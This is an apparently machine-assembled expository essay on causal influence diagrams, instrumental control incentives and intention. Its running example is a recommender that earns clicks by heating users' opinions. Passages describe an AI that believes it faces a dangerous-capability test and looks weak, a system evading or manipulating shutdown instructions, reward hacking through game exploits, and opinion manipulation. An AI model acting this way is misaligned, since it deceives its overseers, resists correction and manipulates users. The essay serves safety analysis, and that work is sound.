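# Causal incentives when an agent can influence variables through unknown pathways

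## Causal models of an agent's decision

An agent that pursues an objective often has reasons to influence other things as well. The study of causal incentives uses a causal model of the agent's situation to identify those things. The standard example is a system that recommends posts to a user and earns reward for clicks. The posts also change the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on. The system can therefore earn high reward by finding posts that suit the user, or by moving the user towards opinions that make clicks easier to get. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses a version in which the designers want the system to adapt to the user's interests but not to manipulate the user.

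Writing the right opinions into the objective would solve the problem, but nobody can say which opinions a recommender ought to leave its users with. The problem is harder when the designers or the system have the causal links wrong. The designers may not realise that posts change opinions, and the system may not have learned this or may have learned a link that does not exist. The system's incentives then depend on whose model of the links one uses, and working them out requires formal tools.

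### Variables, causes and interventions

A *structural causal model* describes how each variable in a set gets its value. In the definition that Everitt and colleagues take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the variables that the model explains are called endogenous. Each endogenous variable has an exogenous variable, which is a random input that stands for everything the model leaves out, and a function that computes its value from its direct causes and that random input. The model also includes a probability distribution over the random inputs, which are independent of one another. Once the inputs have values, the functions determine the values of all the endogenous variables.

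For the recommender, let *D* be the posts, *O* the user's opinion and *U* the clicks. Then the model contains

*O* = *f*(*D*, *ε*₁)

*U* = *g*(*D*, *O*, *ε*₂)

where *ε*₁ covers friends, news and whatever else shapes opinion. Drawing an arrow from each variable to the ones that directly depend on it gives a graph, here *D* → *O*, *D* → *U* and *O* → *U*. The graph may not contain loops. It also holds less than the equations do: a reader can see that opinion depends on posts, but not how strongly or in which direction.

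An *intervention* sets a variable by some process that overrides its usual causes and leaves the rules for all other variables unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. If the gas is on, its level equals the knob setting, from 0 to 3. If someone presses the igniter, the flame equals the gas level, and the meat cooks to match the flame. With the knob at 3, the meat comes out well done. If someone then forces the flame to 1 regardless of the gas level, the model represents this by replacing the flame's equation with "Flame = 1". The meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3, because the effects of an intervention travel only forwards along the arrows.

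Seeing a variable take a value is different from setting it, since an observed value is also evidence about its causes. In the encyclopedia's example, Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on any given day with probability 0.2 and cannot tell when she has it. The deficiency makes her more likely to eat a banana and more likely to get a migraine. Each has probability 0.9 if she is deficient and 0.1 if she is not. Bananas do not cause migraines, but the chance of a migraine is about 0.65 on days when Cheryl eats a banana and about 0.12 on days when she does not, because eating a banana is a sign of the deficiency. If a coin toss decides whether she eats one, the arrow from deficiency to banana disappears, and the chance of a migraine is 0.26 either way. Pearl writes Pr(migraine | banana) for the probability of a migraine when we see her eat a banana, and Pr(migraine | do(banana)) for the probability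 when we set whether she eats one.

The difference can reverse a decision. Suppose Cheryl gains 1 unit of utility from eating a banana and loses 20 from a migraine. With the first kind of probability, eating has an expected utility of about −12 and abstaining about −2.4, so she should not eat the banana. With the second kind, the values are −4.2 and −5.2, so she should eat it. Many philosophers find the first answer absurd, since abstaining would not make a migraine less likely. Causal decision theory gives the second answer because it holds that an agent should treat its own action as an intervention.

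### Adding an agent to the graph

A *causal influence diagram* is a causal graph with three kinds of nodes. *Decision nodes* represent an agent's choices, *utility nodes* represent the quantities whose sum the agent tries to maximize, and *chance nodes* represent all other variables. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, a tutorial by Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), uses a lawn sprinkler to show how an ordinary causal network differs from an influence diagram. Rain affects whether the sprinkler runs, and both affect whether the grass is green. The ordinary network includes the probability that the sprinkler runs given rain, and it becomes an influence diagram when an agent chooses that probability instead.

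Arrows into a decision node are *information links*, which show what the agent can observe when it chooses. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) illustrates them with a system that recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The best intake depends on how active the user is, but the system sees only the step count from a fitness tracker. The diagram therefore has an arrow to the decision from step count but not from physical activity, which the system has to infer from the steps.

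A *directed path* is a route through the graph that follows the arrows forwards. Here, *pathway* means a chain of causal links from the agent's decision to some other variable. In the fuller diagram of the recommender, the user's original opinions shape a model of those opinions, and the system observes that model and picks posts. The posts then affect the user's later opinions, and both the posts and the later opinions affect clicks. Two directed paths run from the decision to the clicks, one direct and one through the user's later opinions. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if influencing that variable can serve as a means to its goal. To check for this incentive, one looks for paths like the second.

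A *policy*, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing. It takes what the agent observes, plus a random input if the agent randomises, and returns a decision. The policy supplies the decision's function, which the model otherwise lacks. The result is an ordinary structural causal model, in which every variable has a probability distribution and interventions work as they did for the grill. The *expected utility* of π is the average of the summed utility nodes in that model, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has higher expected utility.

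Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from reward by trial and error, fits this form with little adjustment. Actions are decisions, states of the environment are chance nodes, and rewards are utilities. *MONA* (2025), a paper on a training method meant to prevent unintended multi-step ways of collecting reward, draws ordinary reinforcement learning as a chain in which an action affects a state, that state affects the next, and each state affects its own reward. One can also treat the choice of a whole policy as a single decision, which lets Everitt and colleagues use diagrams with only one decision node.

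### From advising people to predicting machines

Influence diagrams are decades older than this use of them, and their inventors meant them for people. According to *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, analysts first used them in 1973 to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and to put a value on the information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency collected there. The region had too many possible scenarios for the usual tool, a decision tree, which needs a separate branch for every sequence of events. The analysts found that the diagrams also helped them talk to experts and policy makers.

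Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date the invention of influence diagrams to the mid-1970s. Their original article, *Influence Diagrams*, describes a form that a computer can process and that "people in all walks of life" can understand. According to Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor*, readers had to look for the article in a 1981 technical report, because no journal published it until *Decision Analysis* did in 2005. By then, Shachter's *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (1986) had already supplied an algorithm that finds the optimal policy directly from the diagram, without first converting it to a decision tree.

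Researchers disagree about how much influence diagrams affected artificial intelligence. Pearl, in *Influence Diagrams: Historical and Personal Perspectives* (2005), calls their effect on automated reasoning mild. He says that the original diagrams lacked a formal basis for tasks such as encoding independence and computing efficiently, and that Bayesian networks, which had one, became the focus of research. Boutilier, in *The Influence of Influence Diagrams on Artificial Intelligence*, calls their impact substantial and says they also influenced the field indirectly.

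Decision analysts draw influence diagrams to find the best choice for a client. Everitt and colleagues draw them for a machine learning system being trained to optimise an objective, and ask what the best choice would lead that system to observe, respond to or influence. Their diagrams require causal arrows throughout, whereas many earlier authors required them only downstream of the decision. Everitt and colleagues explain in the 2019 paper that earlier authors looked for observations an agent could ignore mainly because dropping them speeds up the search for an optimal policy. The same graph theory results now help to identify which information a system has a reason to seek. Causal influence diagrams are still in use; *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to state the problem of getting a system to reveal what it knows.

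### What the method takes for granted

The analysis requires someone to know which causal links belong in the diagram. Everitt and colleagues argue that designers often know many of these links, because they follow from how the designers built the agent and its objective. The 2019 paper adds that the analysis is simple enough to repeat over several candidate diagrams when the structure is uncertain. This helps when someone has thought of a link but doubts it, not when nobody has thought of it.

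The analysis also assumes that the agent behaves optimally. Everitt and colleagues concede that perfect rationality is "almost always unrealistic", but defend it as a limit that agents approach as they become more intelligent, so that optimal behaviour gives a clue to what an agent is striving towards. This seems right, but it supports claims about the direction of an agent's behaviour better than predictions of what a given system will do in the near term. A mediocre recommender might never learn to get clicks by influencing users' opinions, even if every optimal recommender would do so.

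The diagrams treat a decision as an intervention, as Cheryl should treat her decision about the banana, so the agent's choice is not evidence about what caused it. Everitt and colleagues note that not all agents reason this way, and that those that don't may need a different theory of incentives. But the two ways of reasoning may differ less than they seem to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if Cheryl is sure she is intervening, she will no longer believe there is an arrow from deficiency to banana, and the two calculations will agree.

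Finally, the graph has to stay the same whatever happens, but in practice an event can determine which links exist afterwards. For example, if a user lets the recommender send notifications, the system gains a new route to the user. A single fixed graph represents this poorly. Decision trees represent it better because they lay out each course of events separately, but they are much larger.

### The world, the designer's diagram and the agent's beliefs

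The 2019 paper also lists the limitation that incentives often depend as much on what an agent believes as on what is true. This matters most when pathways are unknown. The basic theory uses one diagram for everything, but with unknown pathways one needs to keep three things separate.

The *true model* is the causal model that describes how the world actually responds to the agent's actions. The designer's diagram is an attempt to draw this model, and it can leave things out. Everitt and colleagues mention the video game Super Mario, in which the right sequence of moves makes the game run arbitrary code. An agent could in principle use this to give itself reward without playing the game as intended. A diagram of only the game's rules would have no arrow for that. The agent acts on its own *subjective model*, which may lack real links or contain false ones. *Math for AI safety* (2026) stresses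 that an AI agent's model of the world comes from training and not from its engineers, so they cannot assume that it matches their diagram.

The recommender example shows why the separation is needed. Suppose posts do change opinions. If the system has learned this but the designer's diagram omits it, the system can have a reason to steer opinions, and the designer's analysis will miss that reason. If the system has not learned it, its posts will still change opinions, but it will not choose them for that effect.

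Recent formal work includes some of these gaps from the start. In *Unintended Consequences* (2026), Halpern, Piermont and Vierø describe an agent that does not know the true causal model. It assigns probabilities to possible models, intervenes, observes part of the outcome and updates those probabilities. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also starts with an agent that does not know its environment, but adds that the designer cannot specify exactly what they want, so the agent optimises an approximate reward. This is an error about goals, and it can occur even when the agent's causal model is correct. For example, clicks would be an imperfect measure of what a recommender's designers want even if the designers and the system agreed perfectly about the effects of posts.

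Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, give each agent its own diagram and add a "ground truth" diagram of the actual situation, which they say can also be read as the modeller's beliefs. In their example, a person is testing whether an AI system reports its capabilities honestly, and can see those capabilities directly. The system believes that it is being tested for dangerous capabilities and that the person sees only what it chooses to show. Its diagram therefore lacks an information link from its capabilities to the person's decision, and is also wrong about what the person wants. In the actual situation, the system's best policy is honesty, because the person will deploy only an honest system. Given the system's beliefs, its best policy is to look weak whether or not it is. A designer who had the correct diagram and assumed that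 the system shared it would predict honesty, and would be wrong whenever the system was not weak.

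## Which variables an agent gains by influencing

The same definitions apply whether one starts from the true model, the designer's diagram or the agent's own beliefs. A variable has *value of control* if the agent would benefit from setting it, even if the agent has no way to influence it. An *instrumental control incentive* exists only for variables through which the agent's decision affects its utility. A *response incentive* concerns influence in the opposite direction, from a variable to the decision. We assume for now that the model is correct and that the agent knows it.

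### Value of control

In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues quote a description of value of control from the decision analysts Ross Shachter and David Heckerman. It is the most that a decision maker should pay a "hypothetical wizard" to control an uncertain variable in the best possible way. The wizard replaces the function that normally determines a variable *X* with a new function *g*, which may use the same direct causes and the same random input. Write *V*(*π*) for the expected utility of policy *π*, and *V*(*π*, *g*) for its expected utility once *g* is in place. Then *X* has positive value of control if

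max *V*(*π*) < max *V*(*π*, *g*)

where the maximum on the left is over policies and the one on the right is over policies and functions together.

In the system that recommends a calorie intake, the step count is worth controlling because the wizard can supply a function and not just a fixed value. Setting the step count to a constant would be useless, because the system would lose its only evidence about how active the user is. But a function that made the step count track activity more accurately would improve the recommendations. Physical activity is also worth controlling, because more of it makes the user fitter.

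A variable in a diagram can have value of control if a directed path still leads from it to utility after deleting the information links that an optimal policy can ignore. Suppose the calorie system also sees an estimate of walking distance that a program computes from the step count. The system already sees the step count, so the estimate adds no information and its link to the decision is deleted. No path then leads from the estimate to fitness, so the system would gain nothing by controlling the estimate.

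The 2019 paper defined an "intervention incentive" as positive value of control. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, object that this definition includes events an agent cannot bring about. A chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if no move could produce one. Similarly, the opinions a user held before seeing any of the recommender's posts have value of control because they affect later opinions and therefore clicks, but no post can change them.

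Everitt and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They avoided the term "control incentive" because they thought it should apply only to variables that the agent can influence within the model. But they noted that a model only approximates reality, and that the agent may find a route the model lacks. This is a good reason to keep value of control alongside the narrower concept. If a designer has missed a pathway from the decision to *X*, value of control will still identify *X*, provided that the diagram correctly shows the links from *X* to utility.

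### Nested counterfactuals and the narrower definition

To exclude the chess case, a definition should consider only the changes in *X* that the agent's decision can produce, and only their effect on utility. Carey and colleagues illustrate this with a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online, which affects test results both directly and through attendance. They consider how the students would do if the lecture were not online but attendance were what it would have been with the lecture online.

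This is a *nested counterfactual*, because it contains one hypothetical inside another. The inner hypothetical gives the attendance that would follow from the other choice. The outer one gives the test results at that attendance, with the lecture still offline. The random inputs keep the same values in both, so both hypotheticals concern the same students on the same day.

For the recommender, let *O*(*d*) be the opinion the user would have after post *d*. Then *U*(*O* = *O*(*d*)) is the number of clicks that the post actually shown would get if the user had the opinion that *d* would have produced. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, describe this as giving the agent two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through *X* and one that has all the remaining effects. If changing the first copy alone changes the agent's utility, there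 is an instrumental control incentive on *X*.

More exactly, let *c* be the decision context, meaning the values that the agent observes before it chooses. There is an instrumental control incentive on *X* in context *c* if, for every optimal policy, some alternative decision *d* gives

E[*U*(*X* = *X*(*d*)) | *c*] ≠ E[*U* | *c*]

where E is the average over the random inputs under that policy. Statisticians call the difference between the two sides a natural indirect effect.

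The 2020 and 2021 papers word this slightly differently. Carey and colleagues, who call it a "control incentive", require that for every optimal policy, the two sides differ for some alternative decision in some context with positive probability, so the context can vary between optimal policies. Everitt and colleagues fix the context first and leave the choice of *d* implicit. Both versions exclude the chess program's supposed incentive, because if no move affects whether the opponent resigns, *X*(*d*) equals *X* for every move *d* and the two sides are equal.

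### The recommender with numbers

The following numbers are purely illustrative. A political post heats a user's opinion with probability 0.6, and an apolitical post never does. Calm users click apolitical posts with probability 0.5 and political posts with probability 0.4. Heated users click political posts with probability 0.8. The expected clicks per post are then

political: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64

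apolitical: 0.5

so the optimal policy is to show the political post. Now keep the political post but hold the user's opinion as the apolitical post would have left it. Every user stays calm, and the political post earns only 0.4. Since 0.4 differs from 0.64, there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion. In this case the influence on opinion also decides which post wins, because without it the political post would lose by 0.4 to 0.5.

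The definition requires only that the two values differ, so it also covers cases where the agent's influence on a variable lowers its utility. Suppose instead that calm users click political posts with probability 0.7 and heated users with probability 0.5, perhaps because anger drives some of them off the site. The political post now gets a click with probability 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.58 and is still the best choice. If opinions stayed calm, that probability would be 0.7. The recommender therefore has an instrumental control incentive even though it would do better if its posts did not heat anyone. Such an incentive shows that the agent's effect on a variable matters to its utility, but not which way the agent would like to move the variable.

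### The path test

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows an instrumental control incentive on *X* if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through *X* to a utility node. In the fuller diagram of the recommender, the user's later opinions and the clicks lie on such a path, but the original opinions and the system's model of them do not.

An agent has no incentive to influence *X* if no directed path runs from its decision through *X* to its utility. Without such a path, either the decision has no directed path to *X*, or *X* has none to utility. In the first case, changing the decision would leave *X* the same, whatever values the random inputs take. In the second, changing *X* would leave utility the same. Either way, *U*(*X* = *X*(*d*)) equals *U*, so their averages are equal too. This proof uses no probabilities and does not depend on the policy,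 so a designer can rule out the incentive without knowing how strongly the variables affect each other. The designer can also remove an incentive by breaking the path on one side of *X*, for instance by rewarding clicks predicted from the user's original opinions.

The other half of the theorem is that the test is *complete*, meaning that every diagram with a path from the decision through *X* to utility has at least one set of functions that creates the incentive. In one such set, the decision is 0 or 1, each later variable on the path copies the one before it, and every variable off the path is 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal choice is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If *X* instead took the value it would have under decision 0, that 0 would be copied along the rest of the path and utility would be 0. The two utilities differ, so the incentive is present. So no test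 based only on the graph could rule out more cases. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) describes complete criteria as ruling out incentives from the graph "whenever possible".

So a path means that the incentive would exist for some numbers, but it may not exist for the actual ones. For example, heated opinions might make some users click more and others click less by exactly the same amount. The average number of clicks would then stay the same, so there would be no incentive despite the path. In the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues accept that graphs can overstate incentives in this way, but argue that such cases should be rare. They cite a 1995 result by Christopher Meek on a related question. Meek showed that when a causal graph allows two variables to be statistically dependent, they are dependent in almost all probability distributions that fit the graph. Everitt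 and colleagues think this result would probably extend to incentives, but they do not prove it. Even if it does, the incentive may still be very small.

### When the decision responds to a variable

A policy responds to *X* if setting *X* to some value *x* would change the decision for at least one set of values *ε* of the random inputs:

*D*(*x*, *ε*) ≠ *D*(*ε*)

There is a response incentive on *X* if every optimal policy responds to *X*. The policy stays fixed when *X* changes, but the agent's decision can still change because the agent observes something different.

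Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their hypothetical diagram, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of the student's education, and education affects grades. Gender affects none of these. An optimal predictor has to use the high school, so changing an applicant's race could change the school and, through it, the prediction. The model therefore has a response incentive on race, even though race is not one of its inputs. It has no response incentive on gender because gender carries no information about grades.

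The graphical test works the same way. One deletes the information links that an optimal policy can ignore, then looks for a directed path from the variable to the decision. In the example, this removes the link from gender but leaves the path from race through high school. That path would also disappear if the university stopped telling the model which high school an applicant attended.

Everitt and colleagues connect this to *counterfactual fairness*, which requires that a decision would have been the same if the person's race or other sensitive attribute had been different. They prove that a response incentive on a sensitive attribute exists exactly when every optimal policy is unfair in this sense. Better training would not help then, because the unfairness comes from the objective and the available information. A designer who only checked whether the system could benefit from knowing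 an applicant's race would miss the problem, because race would not improve the predictions once the predictor knows the high school.

A response incentive is sometimes desirable. An AI system should respond to an instruction to shut down, so a diagram in which it has no incentive to respond is a warning. But the definition requires only that the decision change when the instruction changes, so a system that responded by evading the instruction would also satisfy the definition. If the system's decisions can affect whether anyone gives the instruction, the system may also have an instrumental control incentive on the instruction. Carey mentions the dangers that a system might ignore shutdown instructions or manipulate them.

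The lecturer's decision shows how far the three concepts can come apart. The lecturer wants good test results. Before deciding, they know how many graduate students are in the class and have read the reviews of their latest paper, but they cannot know which students will fall ill. Illness and the number of graduate students both affect attendance. In the diagram that Carey and colleagues draw, this allows the following:

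| Variable | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive | Response incentive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attendance | possible | possible | no |
| Student illness | possible | no | no |
| Number of graduate students | possible | no | possible |
| Reviews of the lecturer's paper | no | no | no |

### Incentives and intentions

Intention is a separate concept from an instrumental control incentive, though the two are easily confused. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under some other action would make that other action just as good. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were going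 to get the money anyway. The loss of the car is a side effect, since a guarantee that it would be destroyed would not change his mind.

For the formal version, let *π* be the policy that the agent follows, *π*′ an alternative, and *Y* a set of outcomes. The main condition is

*V*(*π*) ≤ *V*(*π*′, with *Y* as under *π*)

and *Y* must not include any outcome that the inequality could do without. The definition uses a set because agents often have several reasons. Someone might give to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, and might keep the money if giving brought only one of these benefits. The definition also picks out the random circumstances in which the agent intends an outcome. If a user falls asleep with a video app running, the recommender gets credit for the viewing time. It does not intend this outcome, because the same would have happened whatever it showed.

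The recommender example shows how an incentive differs from an intention. Suppose heated users also click apolitical posts with probability 0.8, a number the incentive calculation did not need. If the apolitical post were guaranteed to heat as many users as the political one, it would earn 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68. This exceeds the political post's 0.64, so by the rough test the recommender intends to heat opinions. If the probability that calm users click political posts rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the political post earns 0.72 and would earn 0.6 without any heating, so the incentive remains. But the guarantee still raises the apolitical post only to 0.68, so heating opinions is not enough by itself to explain the choice of the political post.

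The rough test can also give an odd answer. Suppose the original numbers hold, except that heated users click apolitical posts with probability only 0.3. With the guarantee, the apolitical post earns 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.38, far below 0.64. The heating therefore does not count as intended under the test, even though the political post would lose without it. This happens because heated opinions are useful here only in combination with political posts, and the test switches to the apolitical post. The full definition applies to outcomes jointly and in particular circumstances, so it may give a different answer.

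Another difference is that an intention belongs to the policy an agent actually follows, whereas an incentive depends on all the optimal policies. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender whose users like either comedy or drama, and who will watch anything that matches their taste or is addictive. Matching each user's taste is optimal, but so is showing everyone addictive videos. Because the second policy ignores taste, there is no response incentive on it, even though a system that follows the first policy always responds to it. The graphical test for intention is still the same as for an instrumental control incentive. An agent can intend an outcome of a variable only if a directed path runs from its decision through that variable to its utility.

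Ward and colleagues give two versions of their definition. The *subjective* version uses the agent's own causal model. They illustrate it with a well-known example from philosophy, in which Louis sets out to kill his uncle, loses control of his car on the way, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he did not know the pedestrian was his uncle. Under this version, an agent cannot intend an outcome that it believes it cannot affect.

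The *behavioural* version applies when nobody can inspect the agent's beliefs. An observer fixes an outcome in the real environment and watches whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, the agent intended the outcome. The observer doesn't need to know the agent's utility. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions coincide if the agent meets two conditions. It must be *robustly optimal*, meaning that it follows an optimal policy after every possible intervention on its environment, and it must depart from the alternative policy only for strictly higher utility. Without the second condition, the agent might keep its old policy even after it had no reason to prefer it, and the observer would miss the intention.

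Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural test to an agent that other researchers had trained to play the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When those researchers put the coin in front of the agent, it kept running to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course. Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When they instructed it to make a user say "banana", it dropped hints until the user said the word and then stopped.

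One test was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read literally, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that the added sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was, or may have changed how it weighed being helpful against being harmless. Under either explanation, the intervention changed something besides the outcome it was supposed to fix. This is hard to avoid with language models, because fixing an outcome through the prompt also gives the model new information.

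### Limits of the analysis

A diagram can show whether an incentive is possible but not how strong it is. The change in clicks when opinions are altered could serve as a measure of strength, but it depends on the alternative used for comparison. In the original recommender example, holding opinions calm reduces clicks by 0.64 − 0.4 = 0.24 per post. If opinions instead changed as they would under a third post that heated every user, the political post would gain 0.16 clicks. Everitt and colleagues leave quantifying an agent's degree of influence to future work.

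The theorems also cover only one decision at a time. An agent that acts repeatedly can be analyzed by treating its whole policy as a single decision, but then the analysis no longer shows which action an incentive belongs to. Another option is to hold all other decisions fixed, but this fails when other agents or other parts of the system adapt. The working group's example is a common reinforcement learning design in which an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them. The actor's utility is the critic's score, and no path leads from the action through the state of the environment to that score. The actor should therefore have no instrumental control incentive on the state. In practice it acts as if it had one, because the critic learns to predict the reward that follows from the state.

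Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive to control a variable is meaningful in practice only if no other variable acts as a proxy for it. An agent with no incentive to control *X* may still have an incentive to control a closely related variable *Y*, and may make the same decisions as if it were trying to control *X*.

Finally, the graph has to be right, and data on the agent's choices and their results may not be enough to check it. Suppose that users' opinions became heated if and only if they were shown political posts, and that those posts got more clicks. The heated opinions might cause the extra clicks, or the posts might cause them directly, with opinions having no effect on clicks. The records of posts, opinions and clicks would look the same in both cases, whatever policy the recommender followed. Everitt and colleagues give a pair of diagrams that data cannot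 distinguish in this way, and only the one with an arrow from the variable to utility has the incentive. To find out which explanation was right, someone would have to change users' opinions by some means other than the posts.

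## When the agent's causal beliefs differ from the world

The incentive analysis so far assumed that the model is correct and that the agent knows it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that incentives also depend on what the agent believes, but leave that extension to future work. The extension is short for a single agent. The agent chooses whatever looks best in its subjective model, so we can find out what it is aiming at by working out its optimal policy and incentives in that model. We then put the chosen action into the true model to find out what happens.

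### Four combinations of belief and fact

In the base version of the recommender example, the political post agitates 60% of users and gets 0.64 clicks, against 0.5 for the apolitical post. In a variant, the link from posts to opinions may be missing, either from the world or from the recommender's beliefs. Without that link, every user stays calm and the political post gets only 0.4 clicks.

| Is the link real? | Does the recommender believe in it? | Post it shows | Clicks it expects | Clicks it gets | Users heated |
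| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Political | 0.64 | 0.64 | 60% |
| Yes | No | Apolitical | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |
| No | Yes | Political | 0.64 | 0.4 | None |
| No | No | Apolitical | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |

When the link is real, a recommender that believes in it shows the political post because that post heats opinions. A recommender that does not know about the link expects the political post to earn only 0.4 clicks, so it shows the apolitical one. As a result, it earns 0.14 fewer clicks per post and does not change users' opinions.

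When the recommender believes in a link that does not exist, it tries to heat opinions and fails. It expects 0.64 clicks and gets 0.4, less than the 0.5 it could have had. This does not harm users, but only because the recommender is wrong about how to influence them. If it learned of a kind of post that does heat opinions, it would have a reason to use such posts.

The recommender chooses a post based on its beliefs, but the post's effects depend on the facts. An incentive derived from the true model therefore predicts what an agent would do if it knew the facts, not what it does when its beliefs are false. In the second row, the true model contains an instrumental control incentive on opinion, but the recommender does not act on it.

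Another assumption behind the table is that a recommender that misses the link believes every user is calm. It might instead believe that a share *h* of users is heated regardless of what it shows them. If it thinks that heated and calm users both click apolitical posts with probability 0.5, it expects 0.8*h* + 0.4(1 − *h*) clicks from a political post and prefers that post whenever *h* exceeds 0.25. If the link is real, the recommender will then heat users' opinions while believing that it is only catering to opinions they already hold.

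### Influence without an aim

In the base example, missing the link kept the recommender from heating anyone, but this depends on the numbers. Suppose calm users click political posts with probability 0.55 instead of 0.4. A recommender that misses the link and assumes all users are calm now expects 0.55 clicks from the political post and 0.5 from the apolitical one. It shows the political post and heats 60% of users. Heated users still click that post with probability 0.8, so it gets 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.70 clicks, more than the 0.55 the recommender expected.

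This recommender's subjective model has no directed path from posts to opinions. The recommender therefore has no instrumental control incentive on opinions in that model, and under the subjective definition of intention it cannot intend to make them more heated. But a recommender that knew about the link would also show the political post, so the users end up the same either way.

The two recommenders would react differently to a new kind of post that calm users click with probability 0.6 and that heats nobody. The recommender whose causal model omits the link would switch to the new post, because 0.6 is more than 0.55. The one whose model includes the link would stay with the political post, which has an expected reward of 0.70 under that model.

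Now suppose there is no new post, but the designers subtract 0.5 from the reward for each user whose opinion becomes heated. For the recommender that knows about the link, the political post is now worth 0.70 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.40, so it switches to the apolitical post. The other recommender believes its posts cannot cause the penalty, so it keeps showing political posts and collects 0.40 per post. An agent that does not know about a link lacks a reason to avoid causing harm through it as well as a reason to exploit it.

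### How sure the agent has to be

An agent can also be unsure whether a link exists. Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2019), in *Causal Games and Causal Nash Equilibrium*, show how such an agent should choose. Let *g* be a causal model that the agent considers possible, and P(*g*) the agent's *credence* in it, meaning the probability the agent gives to its being the true one. The value of an action *a* is then

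Σ P(*g*) × E[*U* | do(*a*), *g*]

where the sum runs over the possible models. The agent works out the expected utility of the action in each model and weights the results by its credences. Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues prove that an agent's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, a standard set of conditions for rational choice under uncertainty, if and only if some set of credences makes the agent rank actions in this way.

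In the base example, let *p* be the recommender's credence that posts change opinions. It expects 0.64 clicks from the political post if they do and 0.4 if they don't. The apolitical post earns 0.5 either way. The political post therefore wins if

0.64*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) > 0.5

which holds when *p* is more than 0.1 / 0.24, or about 0.42. So a recommender that thinks the link probably does not exist may still act on it. With a credence of 0.45, it expects 0.508 clicks from the political post and shows it.

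The threshold depends on how well the political post does without the link. If calm users click political posts with probability *k*, where *k* is below 0.5, the threshold is

(0.5 − *k*) / (0.6 × (0.8 − *k*))

This threshold is about 0.67 for *k* = 0.3 and about 0.24 for *k* = 0.45. Once *k* exceeds 0.5, the recommender shows the political post whatever it believes about the link, as it did when *k* was 0.55. The less the recommender loses by showing a political post if the link does not exist, the weaker its belief in the link needs to be for it to show one.

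We cannot tell from the agent's choice of post whether it doubts that the link exists or thinks the link is weak. A recommender with credence 0.5 in the original link expects 0.52 clicks from a political post. So does one that is certain that political posts heat opinions with probability 0.3 instead of 0.6. Both make the same choice here, although only the first is uncertain which model is true.

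The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues shows how to represent this kind of doubt in a single diagram by adding an unobserved variable that determines how posts affect opinions and giving it a probability distribution. The diagram then includes an arrow from posts to opinions even if the agent thinks posts are very unlikely to have any effect, so the path test will find the possible incentive.

### The designer's error and the agent's error

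A designer who leaves a real link out of the diagram makes a different mistake from an agent that does not believe in the link. Suppose posts change opinions, but the designer's diagram has no arrow from posts to opinions. The path test then rules out an instrumental control incentive on opinions, and with the base numbers the designer predicts that the recommender will show apolitical posts. If the recommender has learned about the link, it will show political posts and heat 60% of users. The designer will have certified a manipulative system as safe. The theorem behind the test is still correct, but the true model does not fit the diagram.

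If the recommender also misses the link, the result depends on the click probabilities. In the base example, it shows apolitical posts and no users become heated, so the designer's prediction is correct by luck. If calm users click political posts with probability 0.55, the designer correctly predicts that the recommender will show political posts, but wrongly predicts that opinions will stay the same. Comparing the recommender's choices with the designer's predictions of those choices would not reveal the mistake, because they match.

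A designer with a perfect diagram of the world can also mispredict the recommender's behavior. If posts influence opinions but the recommender believes they don't, the designer might rely on a penalty for heated opinions, which won't restrain the recommender. If posts don't influence opinions but the recommender believes they do, the designer will predict apolitical posts and see political ones.

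Leaving a real arrow out of the diagram is a more serious error than adding a doubtful one, because it may produce false assurance rather than a false alarm. A cautious designer would therefore draw every link that might be real and every link that the agent might believe in. If this larger diagram has no directed path from the decision through a variable to utility, neither the true model nor the subjective model has one. But a diagram with every conceivable arrow would rule out almost no incentives.

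### Mental models as separate diagrams

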